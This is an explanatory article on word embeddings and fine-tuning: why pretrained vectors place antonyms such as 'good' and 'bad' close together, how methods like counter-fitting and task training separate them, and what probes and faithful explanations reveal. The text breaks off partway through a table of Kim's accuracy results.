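# Do pretrained word embeddings show how a fine-tuned model understands words?

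## Word vectors, fine-tuning and two kinds of word meaning

A word vector, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word. Models learn these numbers from large collections of ordinary text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar numbers. Developers often fine-tune such a pretrained model, which means training it further for one job, such as sorting customer reviews into positive and negative. People often use distances between word vectors to describe what a model has learned about language. It is less clear whether the distances learned in pretraining still describe the model after fine-tuning.

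A sentiment classifier labels texts as positive or negative, so it would label "The food was good" positive and "The food was bad" negative. In many pretrained embeddings, though, "bad" is one of the nearest neighbours of "good", because people write the two words in much the same sentences. A user who relied on those neighbours to explain how the classifier handles "good" would call the two words similar, even though the classifier treats them as opposites.

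### How text becomes vectors

The idea behind word vectors is older than the models. In the 1950s the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings, an observation now known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but sees that people sauté ongchoi with garlic, serve it over rice and mention its leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" keep the same company. (It is water spinach.)

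The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, where each cell records how often the word at the top occurs near the word on the left:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how close two vectors **a** and **b** are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

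cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have larger counts, and so longer vectors, whatever they mean. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "information" and "digital", and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

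Later methods replace counting with prediction. The word2vec program starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it processes text. When "apricot" appears near "jam", the program changes the two words' vectors to raise their dot product. It also picks a few random words, such as "Tolstoy", and changes their vectors to lower their dot product with "apricot". Each word ends up with a vector of between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and no single number has a clear interpretation. Whether a word expresses praise or blame affects its vector only by affecting which words appear near it.

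Word2vec produces static vectors, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Newer models compute contextual vectors, which are different for each occurrence of a word. The best-studied of these models is BERT, a transformer trained largely to fill in blanked-out words. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding words. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's book, reproduces a map of BERT's vectors for "die" in many sentences, in which the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters. A transformer still has static vectors at its input, and it builds the contextual ones from them layer by layer. A statement about "the model's vector for a word" therefore needs to specify the layer and, above the input, the sentence.

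Cosines between contextual vectors also need more careful interpretation. In the final layer of BERT and similar models, two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, because a few dimensions with very large values dominate the calculation. A raw cosine of 0.9 may therefore indicate that two words are closely related in one vector space but be almost uninformative in another. *Masked Language Models* recommends standardising the vectors first, by subtracting the mean from each dimension and dividing by the standard deviation. Even then, cosines tend to understate the similarity that people see between very frequent words.

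### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, or of its word vectors, on a particular task. For a sentiment classifier built on BERT, developers put a small new component, the classification head, on top of the pretrained layers. The model condenses the whole input into one vector **h**, and the head multiplies this by a table of weights W:

**y** = softmax(**h**W)

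The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, one for each label. Training on labelled reviews adjusts W until the probabilities fit the labels. Developers can freeze the pretrained layers and train only W, or train the pretrained layers as well. According to *Masked Language Models*, reasonable accuracy usually requires only minimal changes to the pretrained model, often only in its last few layers.

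### Dictionary meaning, general meaning and task meaning

"Meaning" can refer to at least three things in this setting, and arguments about embeddings often slide from one to another.

A word's dictionary meaning is its senses and their relations to other senses, as a lexicographer records them. For example, "good" and "bad" are antonyms. By the formal definition Jurafsky and Martin give, two words are synonyms if one can replace the other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true.

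A word's general meaning is what its use in ordinary text conveys, as captured by its pretrained embedding. It includes information that dictionaries often leave out, such as topic, register and the words that usually appear nearby, and it blurs some distinctions that dictionaries draw sharply. "Coffee" and "cup" share hardly any features, but they often appear together because they belong to the same everyday event.

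Task meaning is the difference a word makes to the output of a model trained for a task. If f(s, w) is the model's output on a sentence s with the word w in a certain slot, the difference in task meaning between words a and b in that sentence is f(s, a) − f(s, b). For example, if a classifier gives "The food was good" a 0.97 probability of being positive and "The food was bad" 0.04, the difference is 0.93. A swap test measures this directly by exchanging the words and recording the change in output. The result depends on the sentence. If "not" is added before the adjective, a competent classifier should reverse the sign of the difference.

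This definition resembles the one for synonymy, but it refers to the model's output instead of truth. Two words can meet either definition without meeting the other. Swapping "water" for "H₂O" doesn't change whether a sentence is true, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that "H₂O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. A classifier trained to separate scientific articles from travel writing could well rely on that difference, in which case the two synonyms would push its output in opposite directions.

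Some readers will refuse to call an effect on output "meaning", and they have a case. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, stresses that people know what "red" means through experience of red things, which no chain of words can replace. He also retells the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who cannot read Chinese follows instructions for matching input characters to output characters. The matches look perfect from outside, but the person still knows no Chinese. A sentiment classifier also matches inputs to outputs, and it has only two outputs. Task meaning also includes accidental patterns in the training data. If the training reviews happened to mention Tuesdays mostly in complaints, the word "Tuesday" would lower the score, even though the word is not negative in English.

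A different objection comes from linguistics. In *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, Pavlick (2022) distinguishes two processes in a language model, one that turns text into internal representations and one that turns those representations into behaviour. She argues that a model may represent word meanings well and still behave badly, and that judging it mainly by its behaviour confuses performance with competence. On that view, meaning belongs to the first process, and what this section calls task meaning is partly a product of the second.

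Wittgenstein, on the other side, saw language as something people use in many "language games", each with its own rules. Sorting reviews is a very small game, in which a word's only use is its effect on the label. The objection from experience doesn't favour general meaning either, since pretrained embeddings come from text alone and have no more contact with red things than a classifier does. Pavlick notes that linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have not agreed on what semantic structure is. It seems safest to treat "task meaning" as a name for a word's measurable effect on the output, without implying that the model understands anything.

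### When "cat" is similar to "man"

An early statement of the difference comes from a critique of how researchers graded word vectors. The standard test used a list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. On one popular list, WS-353, "money" and "cash" score 9.15 out of 10, while "stock" and "jaguar" score 0.92. Researchers ranked the pairs by the cosine between their vectors and graded the vectors by how closely that ranking matched the human one.

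Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, objected that scoring word vectors against human similarity ratings presupposes one right kind of similarity. Vectors learned from co-occurrence can fairly be expected to reflect general similarity, but vectors that a network learns while training for a specific task reflect whatever that task requires. The paper's example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. A tagger's vectors for "cat" and "man" may be similar because both words are nouns, though they differ in meaning. Those vectors would score worse against human ratings, which is unfair because tagging doesn't require distinguishing the two words.

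Unlike "good" and "bad", the words in this example are far apart in general meaning but close together in the task. Faruqui and colleagues offered it as an illustration and did not train a tagger to measure the effect. They were also discussing vectors that a network learns for a task, so the example doesn't show how far fine-tuning moves vectors that start from general text. Two 2015 papers they cite, by Tsvetkov and colleagues and by Schnabel and colleagues, provide firmer support. These papers found no strong correlation between scores on similarity lists and performance on tasks such as text classification, parsing and sentiment analysis. Their advice was to judge vectors by the task they will be used for. By the same reasoning, if a general test is a poor measure of task vectors, general vectors may not reliably show how a model trained for a task understands words.

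### Probes and faithful explanations

Researchers often train a probe to find out what a model's vectors contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a sentiment model. Researchers run texts through the trained model and save the vectors from one of its layers. They then train a second, small classifier, the probe, to predict a different property from those vectors, such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

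A probe's success can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may have memorised which words go with which labels, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov reviews, guard against this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting that score from the real one. Second, and harder to rule out, the model may never use the information the probe finds. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used training data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property from the resulting models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same warning about current models, whose activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. However, Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues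 in which properties that were easier to extract were more likely to guide the model's predictions. For fine-tuned classifiers, a probe can therefore show that general meaning survives in the vectors, but showing that this meaning affects the output requires separate evidence.

An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words responsible for each decision. It actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system's help, even though the highlights are unconnected to the model's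 reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot test its faithfulness.

Embedding-based explanations are especially prone to this confusion. A neighbour list that puts "excellent" beside "great" looks right to anyone who knows English, even if the classifier treats the two words quite differently. A list that puts "bad" beside "good" at least arouses suspicion. One test Jacovi and Goldberg describe is whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. Someone who relied on the second list would expect the classifier's output to stay the same when "bad" replaced "good" in a review, but it would change.

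They also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. An explanation based on word vectors might be faithful for a classifier that sorts news by topic and much less faithful for one that sorts reviews by sentiment. The field still has no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

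### Changed vectors and changed use

Fine-tuning can change the word vectors, how the model uses them, or both, and the two changes are easy to confuse. If the vectors change, "good" and "bad" may start close together and end up far apart. If the model uses the vectors differently, a difference between them that had little effect before may now determine the output.

As a toy example, suppose "good" has the vector (10, 1) and "bad" has the vector (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. A classifier trained on these fixed vectors learns to give the first number zero weight and multiply the second by 3. It scores "good" at 3 and "bad" at −3, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 of being positive. The classifier therefore gives opposite labels to two words whose vectors are very similar. If the vectors were changed to (1, 1) and (1, −1), their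 cosine would fall to 0, but the same classifier would still produce the same outputs.

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so two words can differ in a way that barely affects their cosine but determines the label. When a classifier is trained on top of a frozen model, as in the first half of the toy case, the pretrained vectors stay exactly the same, and everything the classifier learns about sentiment is in the weights applied to them. When developers train the whole model, both the vectors and the weights can change. In a transformer, the input vectors may barely move while the contextual vectors several layers up change a great deal. Measuring distances before and after training is therefore evidence only about the first claim. If replacing "good" with "bad" flips the label, the words differ in task meaning, but the flip does not show whether training moved the vectors or only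 changed the weights.

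## Why pretrained vectors place opposites close together

The linguist Lynne Murphy defines antonyms as word pairs that share all their contextually relevant properties but one, and *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) takes this definition as its starting point. "Cheap" and "expensive", for example, are both adjectives about price, and both describe hotels, tickets and wine. They differ only in which end of the scale they refer to. Either word fits in a sentence such as "The hotel near the station was ___".

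Training on co-occurrence gives words that share these slots similar vectors. Word2vec raises the dot product of "cheap" and "hotel" whenever the two occur together, and does the same for "expensive" and "hotel". This moves the vectors for "cheap" and "expensive" toward those of the same neighbours, so they end up close together even though word2vec never has to compare the two words directly.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose a small collection of text contains these words with the following frequencies (the numbers are invented):

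| | hotel | tickets | wine | luxury | lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 60 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| expensive | 50 | 30 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| molten | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

The cosine between "cheap" and "expensive" is

(60·50 + 50·30 + 30·45 + 2·20) / (√7,004 · √5,825) = 5,890 / 6,387 ≈ 0.92

The cosine between "molten" and either of the other words is about 0.01.

The counts do contain some information about how the two words differ in meaning. "Expensive" occurs with "luxury" ten times as often as "cheap" does, and a person who saw only that column could guess which word was which. But deleting the column raises the cosine only from 0.92 to 0.95, because cosine sums over all the contexts, and the many that the two words share outweigh the one that distinguishes them.

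Real vectors show the same pattern. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists nearest neighbours from GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors that Stanford researchers computed from co-occurrence counts. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Those of "east" were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast".

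### SimLex-999, a test that penalises the error

For years the standard test, WS-353, did not penalize vectors for placing opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together, because its raters were instructed to consider antonyms "similar".

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built a stricter list, *SimLex-999*. They had 500 people rate the similarity of 999 word pairs from 0 to 6, with about 50 people rating each pair. They gave the raters synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" as the standard of similarity, and warned them that related words such as "car" and "tyre" are not necessarily similar. Most of the pairs came from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word that a given word brought to mind. People often answer with an opposite, so the source included pairs such as "good" and "evil". Scores on the list are rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking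 and 0 means no relation. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.67.

GloVe vectors trained on recent text still do poorly on SimLex-999. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained one set on Wikipedia and newswire, which scored 0.338, and another on Dolma, a large mixture of web pages, books and Reddit posts, which scored 0.270. They also examined the ten pairs on which each set differed most from the human ratings. All ten of the Dolma pairs were antonyms with cosines that were too high, such as "agree" and "argue", as were six of the ten pairs for the other set. The Dolma collection is about 18 times larger, so extra text alone evidently does not remove the error, although the two collections also contain different kinds of text.

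### Pushing opposites apart with a dictionary

If co-occurrence doesn't separate antonyms well, a dictionary can supply the missing information. Mrkšić and colleagues' method, counter-fitting, adjusts pretrained vectors to reduce a total penalty with three parts. The distance between two original vectors is d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), and d′(u, w) is the distance after adjustment.

- Antonym repel adds max(0, 1 − d′(u, w)) for every pair of known antonyms.
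- Synonym attract adds d′(u, w) for every pair of known synonyms.
- Vector space preservation adds max(0, d′(u, w) − d(u, w)) for every pair of words that started out as close neighbours, so that words the dictionary does not mention keep their original company.

In the invented example, "cheap" and "expensive" start at a distance of 0.08, which gives an antonym penalty of 0.92. The penalty reaches zero when the vectors are at right angles, and moving them further apart doesn't lower it any more. Counter-fitting is therefore designed to make opposites look like unrelated words, with a cosine of 0, rather than point in opposite directions.

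The constraints came from WordNet, a hand-built database of word senses, and the Paraphrase Database, which researchers extracted automatically from text. Together they provided 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop and raised GloVe's SimLex-999 score from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52, while the synonyms alone raised it to 0.46, which suggests that misplaced opposites accounted for much of GloVe's low score. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

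Counter-fitting also improved some word pairs that were not in its constraint lists. On a second set of vectors, Mrkšić and colleagues picked out 17 word pairs with especially large errors. Counter-fitting fixed eight of them, including five that were not in the lists but moved because their neighbours did.

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) introduced Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting. Counter-fitting moves each antonym pair without regard to where most other words are, whereas Attract-Repel compares each pair with the other words in a small batch. It pulls two synonyms together until they are closer to each other, by a set margin, than to any other word in the batch. It pushes two antonyms apart until they are at least as far from each other as from any other word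 in the batch. A penalty keeps every vector near its original position. Both methods were tested on a re-rated version of SimLex-999, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The score for English vectors rose from 0.32 to 0.50 with counter-fitting and to 0.65 with Attract-Repel.

As a control, the 2017 paper also applied Attract-Repel to random vectors, which contain no information from text, and the English score rose from 0.01 to 0.54. Most of the information about similarity that the improved vectors show on this test could therefore have come from the dictionaries. A high SimLex score after such treatment is weak evidence about what the original vectors captured from co-occurrence.

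### When "Chinese" and "Indian" are opposites

Mrkšić and colleagues cared about opposites because they worked on dialogue systems that help people find a restaurant, specifically on the component that tracks what the user has asked for. Their tracker recorded requests as slots and values, such as "price: expensive" or "food: Indian". It could only match exact strings, so it would miss a user who asked for somewhere "pricey". One remedy is a list of rephrasings for each value, which word vectors can generate automatically by including every word within a certain distance of, say, "expensive". With raw GloVe vectors, that list may well include "cheaper", and the system would then recommend expensive restaurants to a user who asked for cheaper ones.

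Antonyms from a dictionary solve only part of this problem. In a restaurant system, "Chinese" and "Indian" are values of the same slot, and a user who asks for one does not want the other, but no dictionary lists them as antonyms. The paper therefore adds its own constraints, which treat all the values of a slot as mutual antonyms. The same constraints would harm a classifier that sorts articles into food, sport and politics, because it should treat "Chinese restaurant" and "Indian restaurant" alike.

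They tested the resulting lists on two sets of dialogues:

| Source of the rephrasings | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 73.4 | 62.8 |

For restaurants, unmodified GloVe vectors produced 3.9 points of the improvement and counter-fitting added only 0.9. The GloVe vectors were already useful there even though they place opposites close together, perhaps because the distance cut-off was tuned on separate dialogues and could be set to let in few false synonyms. For tourist information, GloVe added 0.4 points and counter-fitting a further 1.9, but that test had only 225 dialogues.

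The second dialogue experiment, in the 2017 paper, removed the lists. The new tracker read word vectors directly and kept them fixed during training, so it had to recognise an unfamiliar word from its vector alone. Mrkšić and colleagues warned that ordinary vectors could lead such a tracker to match "inexpensive" to "expensive" or "northern" to "south". With Attract-Repel vectors, the share of English dialogue turns in which the tracker had every request right rose from 77.6% to 80.9%. A competing set of vectors reached 81.6%, though it scored only 0.32 on the SimLex similarity test, against 0.65 for Attract-Repel. The researchers concluded that large gains on SimLex do not always bring large gains on a task, which agrees with the earlier finding that similarity lists predict task performance poorly.

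### Contrasts that cosine does not register

Pretrained vectors may contain the contrast between opposites even when opposites appear in each other's neighbour lists. A classifier could learn to rely on a clue such as the "luxury" column in the invented table.

Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, tested whether pretrained vectors contain information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. They trained a classifier to decide from two static vectors whether the words were synonyms or antonyms, and tested it on pairs made up entirely of new words. Its accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the vectors. They then trained a small network to map the vectors into a new space, with synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. With the mapped vectors, accuracy rose to between 0.75 and 0.88. The network was trained on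 labelled pairs, but none included the test words, so the information it used to distinguish the test pairs must have come from the words' original vectors. Some opposites remained close even after mapping, including "give" and "receive", and "ceiling" and "floor".

In the same paper, a simple linear classifier using unmodified vectors from FastText, another static model, correctly labelled the sentiment of 86% of IMDB film reviews. Adding the mapped vectors raised this to 88%, and raised accuracy on book reviews from 69% to 77%. Ordinary vectors thus carry enough information about praise and blame to support a decent sentiment classifier, though making the contrast easier to find can still help.

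Luisto repeated the comparison with newer vectors, including BERT's static vectors and those from two OpenAI embedding models. Synonym pairs and antonym pairs had similar distributions of cosines. Logistic regression, which looks for one flat boundary between the two groups, was right 47% to 52% of the time on pairs of unseen words, no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, was right 64% to 85% of the time, with the best result on vectors from the larger OpenAI model.

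Logistic regression's flat boundary might fail even if the vectors encoded the contrast very clearly, because Luisto mainly described a pair by the difference between its two vectors. Reversing the order of the words reverses the sign of that difference, and a flat boundary tends to place a difference and its negative on opposite sides, even though "hot, cold" and "cold, hot" are equally antonyms. A more interesting explanation, proposed with a 2021 method that Luisto reviews, is that antonyms differ on a few important dimensions, which vary from pair to pair. This fits the co-occurrence account, since "luxury" helps to separate "expensive" from "cheap" but does little to separate "hot" from "cold".

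In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built groups of Turkish synonyms from 15 million words and phrases. They report that raising the similarity threshold often fails to keep antonyms out of a group, because many antonyms are as close as true synonyms. They had to train a separate classifier on 843,000 labelled pairs to distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

### Clusters of praise and blame

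Some positive and negative words form separate groups in RoBERTa-base, a model closely related to BERT, although the neighbour lists might suggest that they are thoroughly mixed together. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the static input vectors for the model's 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters. One cluster centred on "horrible", "bizarre", "ridiculous", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another on "incredible", "fantastic", "remarkable", "amazing" and "magnificent".

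To check that they weren't reading patterns into the lists, the authors compared the clusters with published ratings of how pleasant people find words. They split the ratings into eight bands and calculated how likely each cluster's mix of bands would be if its words were drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the "horrible" cluster, 270 of the 340 rated words (79%) fell into the three least pleasant bands, compared with 18% of all rated words. In total, 27 clusters had a mix of ratings too lopsided to attribute to chance. The authors caution that such a cluster may reflect a property that is only correlated with pleasantness.

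The same clustering also groups other opposites together. "Smaller" and "bigger" are both near the centre of a cluster of comparative adjectives, and "northern" and "southern" share a cluster of geographical terms. A cluster of emotion words includes both "sadness" and "excitement". Most clusters showed no special relation to pleasantness.

Co-occurrence can plausibly explain both halves of this result, though the study did not test this. People use "bigger" and "smaller" to compare the sizes of the same objects, so the two words share nearly all their contexts. "Horrible" and "magnificent" share fewer, because writers tend to call accidents and smells horrible, and views and cathedrals magnificent. Whether a pretrained model separates praise from blame may therefore depend on the words. Strong, specialised words of praise and blame can form their own groups, while pairs such as "good" and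 "bad", which apply to almost anything, are more likely to stay close.

### Opposites in larger language models

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed the static input vectors of two larger open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through training. Distances between the vectors came to correlate with SimLex-999 ratings within the first 10,000 steps. They also matched human judgements of similarity much better than judgements of mere relatedness, whereas the vectors Hill and colleagues tested in 2014 all captured association better than similarity. This improvement doesn't show that the newer vectors separate antonyms, because a model can get a fair SimLex score from the many pairs that aren't opposites.

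More direct evidence suggests that the old pattern persists. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes antonyms as often sharing a cluster in transformers' input vectors, and looks for the contrast along a separate "polarity axis" inside each cluster. Using a different axis for each cluster fits the idea that the dimensions separating opposites vary from pair to pair.

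Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared distance with probing in three models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. They measured cosines at the input, middle and final layers. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the input, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, cosines for every kind of pair also converged towards the same high value, though a slight separation returned in Llama's final layer. The convergence partly reflects the inflated cosines common in later layers.

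For the probes, they placed pairs of words in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". Each probe had to say whether a pair consisted of synonyms, antonyms, a general word followed by a specific one, the reverse, or two unrelated words. Guessing would be right a fifth of the time. At the best layer, probes recognised these shares of the synonym and antonym pairs:

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
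|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |

Antonymy was the easiest of the four meaning relations for the probes to detect in all three models, although cosine similarity captures almost none of it. Some of that success may come from probes detecting prefixes, since many English antonyms differ by one, as "happy" and "unhappy" do. Diera and Scherp also altered some of the internal features that the probes relied on. In Llama this reliably changed the probes' answers, but the researchers did not test whether it changed the text the model produced.

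Results for whole sentences are less clear. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared the effect of replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym and with an antonym. None of the models clearly showed the expected result, which is that the antonym moves the sentence's vector much further. The gap between the two varied widely across models. It was about 50% for SimCSE, a model built for comparing sentences, and about 15% for OpenELM, a general language model.

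How researchers extract the vectors also matters. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations that a language model formed after 48 demonstrations scored 0.71 on SimLex-999 by cosine and 0.77 by a rank-based measure. BERT, the best ordinary embedding in that comparison, scored 0.58. A language model can therefore represent similarity much better than an ordinary embedding's neighbour list suggests.

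## How training on a task separates words

As the earlier toy example showed, training can separate "good" and "bad" either by giving a large weight to a small difference between their vectors or by moving the vectors apart. A very simple classifier can show how each method works and why the two have different effects on words missing from the task data.

The classifier averages the vectors of the n words in a review, **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, and multiplies the average by a weight vector **u**:

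**v** = (**x**₁ + … + **x**ₙ) / n

p = σ(**u** · **v**)

The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score **u** · **v** into p, the probability that the review is positive. Replacing word b with word a changes the score by **u** · (**x**ₐ − **x**_b) / n, so only the part of **x**ₐ − **x**_b that lies along **u** affects the output.

### Using a difference that is already there

Dividing the toy vectors by ten gives (1, 0.1) for "good" and (1, −0.1) for "bad", and their cosine is still 0.98. With the vectors frozen and **u** = (0, 50), the one-word review "good" scores 5 and the one-word review "bad" scores −5, giving probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

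A weight of 50 is large, however, and developers often limit weights to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. If the length of **u** could not exceed 3, the scores could be no further apart than 0.3 and −0.3, and the probabilities no further apart than 0.57 and 0.43. How well a model can do with frozen vectors therefore depends on how far pretraining has already separated the words that the task needs to distinguish.

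Pretrained embeddings seem to contain quite a lot of information about sentiment already. In *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) looked for a rotation of the whole vector space that would gather sentiment into a single dimension. Their method starts from a list of words labelled positive or negative, and adjusts the rotation until words with different labels are far apart on that dimension and words with the same label are close together. A rotation preserves every distance and cosine between word vectors, so each word keeps the same neighbours.

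They used a word's position on that one dimension as its sentiment score. On the task from a public competition to rank words and phrases by sentiment, their ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.654 with the reference ranking, against 0.626 for the competition's winner. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and 0.654 means that about 83% of pairs were in the right order. The dimension also worked for kinds of words that weren't on the list. The list contained no hashtags, but "#blessed" and "#happy" were among the ten most positive words in the Twitter vectors.

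Rothe and colleagues also trained a network to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It labelled 66.6% of tweets correctly with the original 400-dimensional vectors and 64.6% with a four-dimensional version made by the same method. The network also received scores from sentiment word lists, so the vectors were not its only source of information about sentiment. Even so, a few directions in the original space evidently held most of the information in the vectors that was useful for this task.

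### How training moves a vector

When training can change the word vectors too, it adjusts them to reduce the classifier's error. The usual measure of error for one review is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The derivative of L with respect to the score is p − y. The derivative of the score with respect to any one word vector is **u**/n. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for each occurrence of a word:

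(p − y)**u** / n

Training multiplies this gradient by a small number, η, and subtracts the result from the word's vector. In a positive review p − y is negative, so every word's vector moves in the direction of **u**, while in a negative review it moves the opposite way. The moves are larger when the classifier is further from the right answer and smaller when the review is longer.

In "The food was good", the formula gives "the" exactly the same push as "good". The two words separate only over many reviews, as some pushes add up and others cancel. Suppose "good" occurs 90 times in positive reviews and 30 times in negative ones, "bad" 20 and 100 times, and "film" 200 times in each. Early in training, when p is close to 0.5 for every review, each occurrence contributes a push of about +½ in a positive review and −½ in a negative one. The totals are about +30 for "good", −40 for "bad" and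 0 for "film", in units of η**u**/n.

In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a small model with attention, the mechanism transformers use to weight the words in a text. One training step moves each word's vector along the output vector in proportion to the word's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, plus a small error. The proof assumes random starting vectors and a fixed output vector. The word vectors showed much the same pattern when the researchers trained all the parameters on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews until the model stopped improving.

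They acknowledge that this account covers how often words occur with each label but not how words combine. The averaging classifier has the same limitation. It can lower the score whenever "not" appears, because the word is more common in complaints, but it can't learn that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it.

In the two-dimensional example, let **u** be (0, 5) and let the reviews again be single words. "Good" starts with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. With η = 0.1, one step moves its vector from (1, 0.1) to about (1, 0.29), and "bad" moves to (1, −0.29). Their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.85. If further training moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, the scores are 5 and −5, the same as with frozen vectors and a weight of 50. In practice, **u** has its own gradient, (p − y)**v**, so training usually changes both **u** and the word vectors.

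### Kim's two copies of each word

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) is the best-known early demonstration that training on a task moves the vectors of words such as "good" and "bad". Kim's network has 300 filters, each of which computes a number from every run of three, four or five neighbouring words in a sentence. The network keeps only each filter's largest number, and a final layer turns these 300 numbers into probabilities for the labels. The word vectors came from word2vec, trained on 100 billion words of Google News.

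One version of the network had two channels, each with its own copy of every word vector. The copies started out identical. Each filter processed both copies and added the results, but training changed only one copy. The frozen copy therefore provided a direct comparison for the tuned one. Kim trained this network on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and then listed the nearest neighbours in each channel:

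| Word | Frozen copy | Tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |

After training, "good" and "bad" no longer appeared in each other's lists of most similar words. Training on labeled sentences separated the two words without the lists of antonyms that counter-fitting requires. (Kim writes that "bad" is the most similar word to "good" in word2vec, but his table puts "great" first.)

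"Great" also disappeared from the neighbours of "good", although both words are positive. Kim says "good" is arguably closer in sentiment to "nice" than to "great". One possible explanation is that "great" occurs in a more one-sided set of reviews than "good" does, so gradient updates move it further in the same direction and away from "good". Kim did not test this explanation.

The exclamation mark had no pretrained vector and started with random numbers. After training, its neighbours included "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific", so its position reflected the reviews it appeared in.

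### How much moving the vectors helps

Kim compared the accuracy of four versions of the network on seven tasks. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Random start, tuned | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, tuned | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (MR) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
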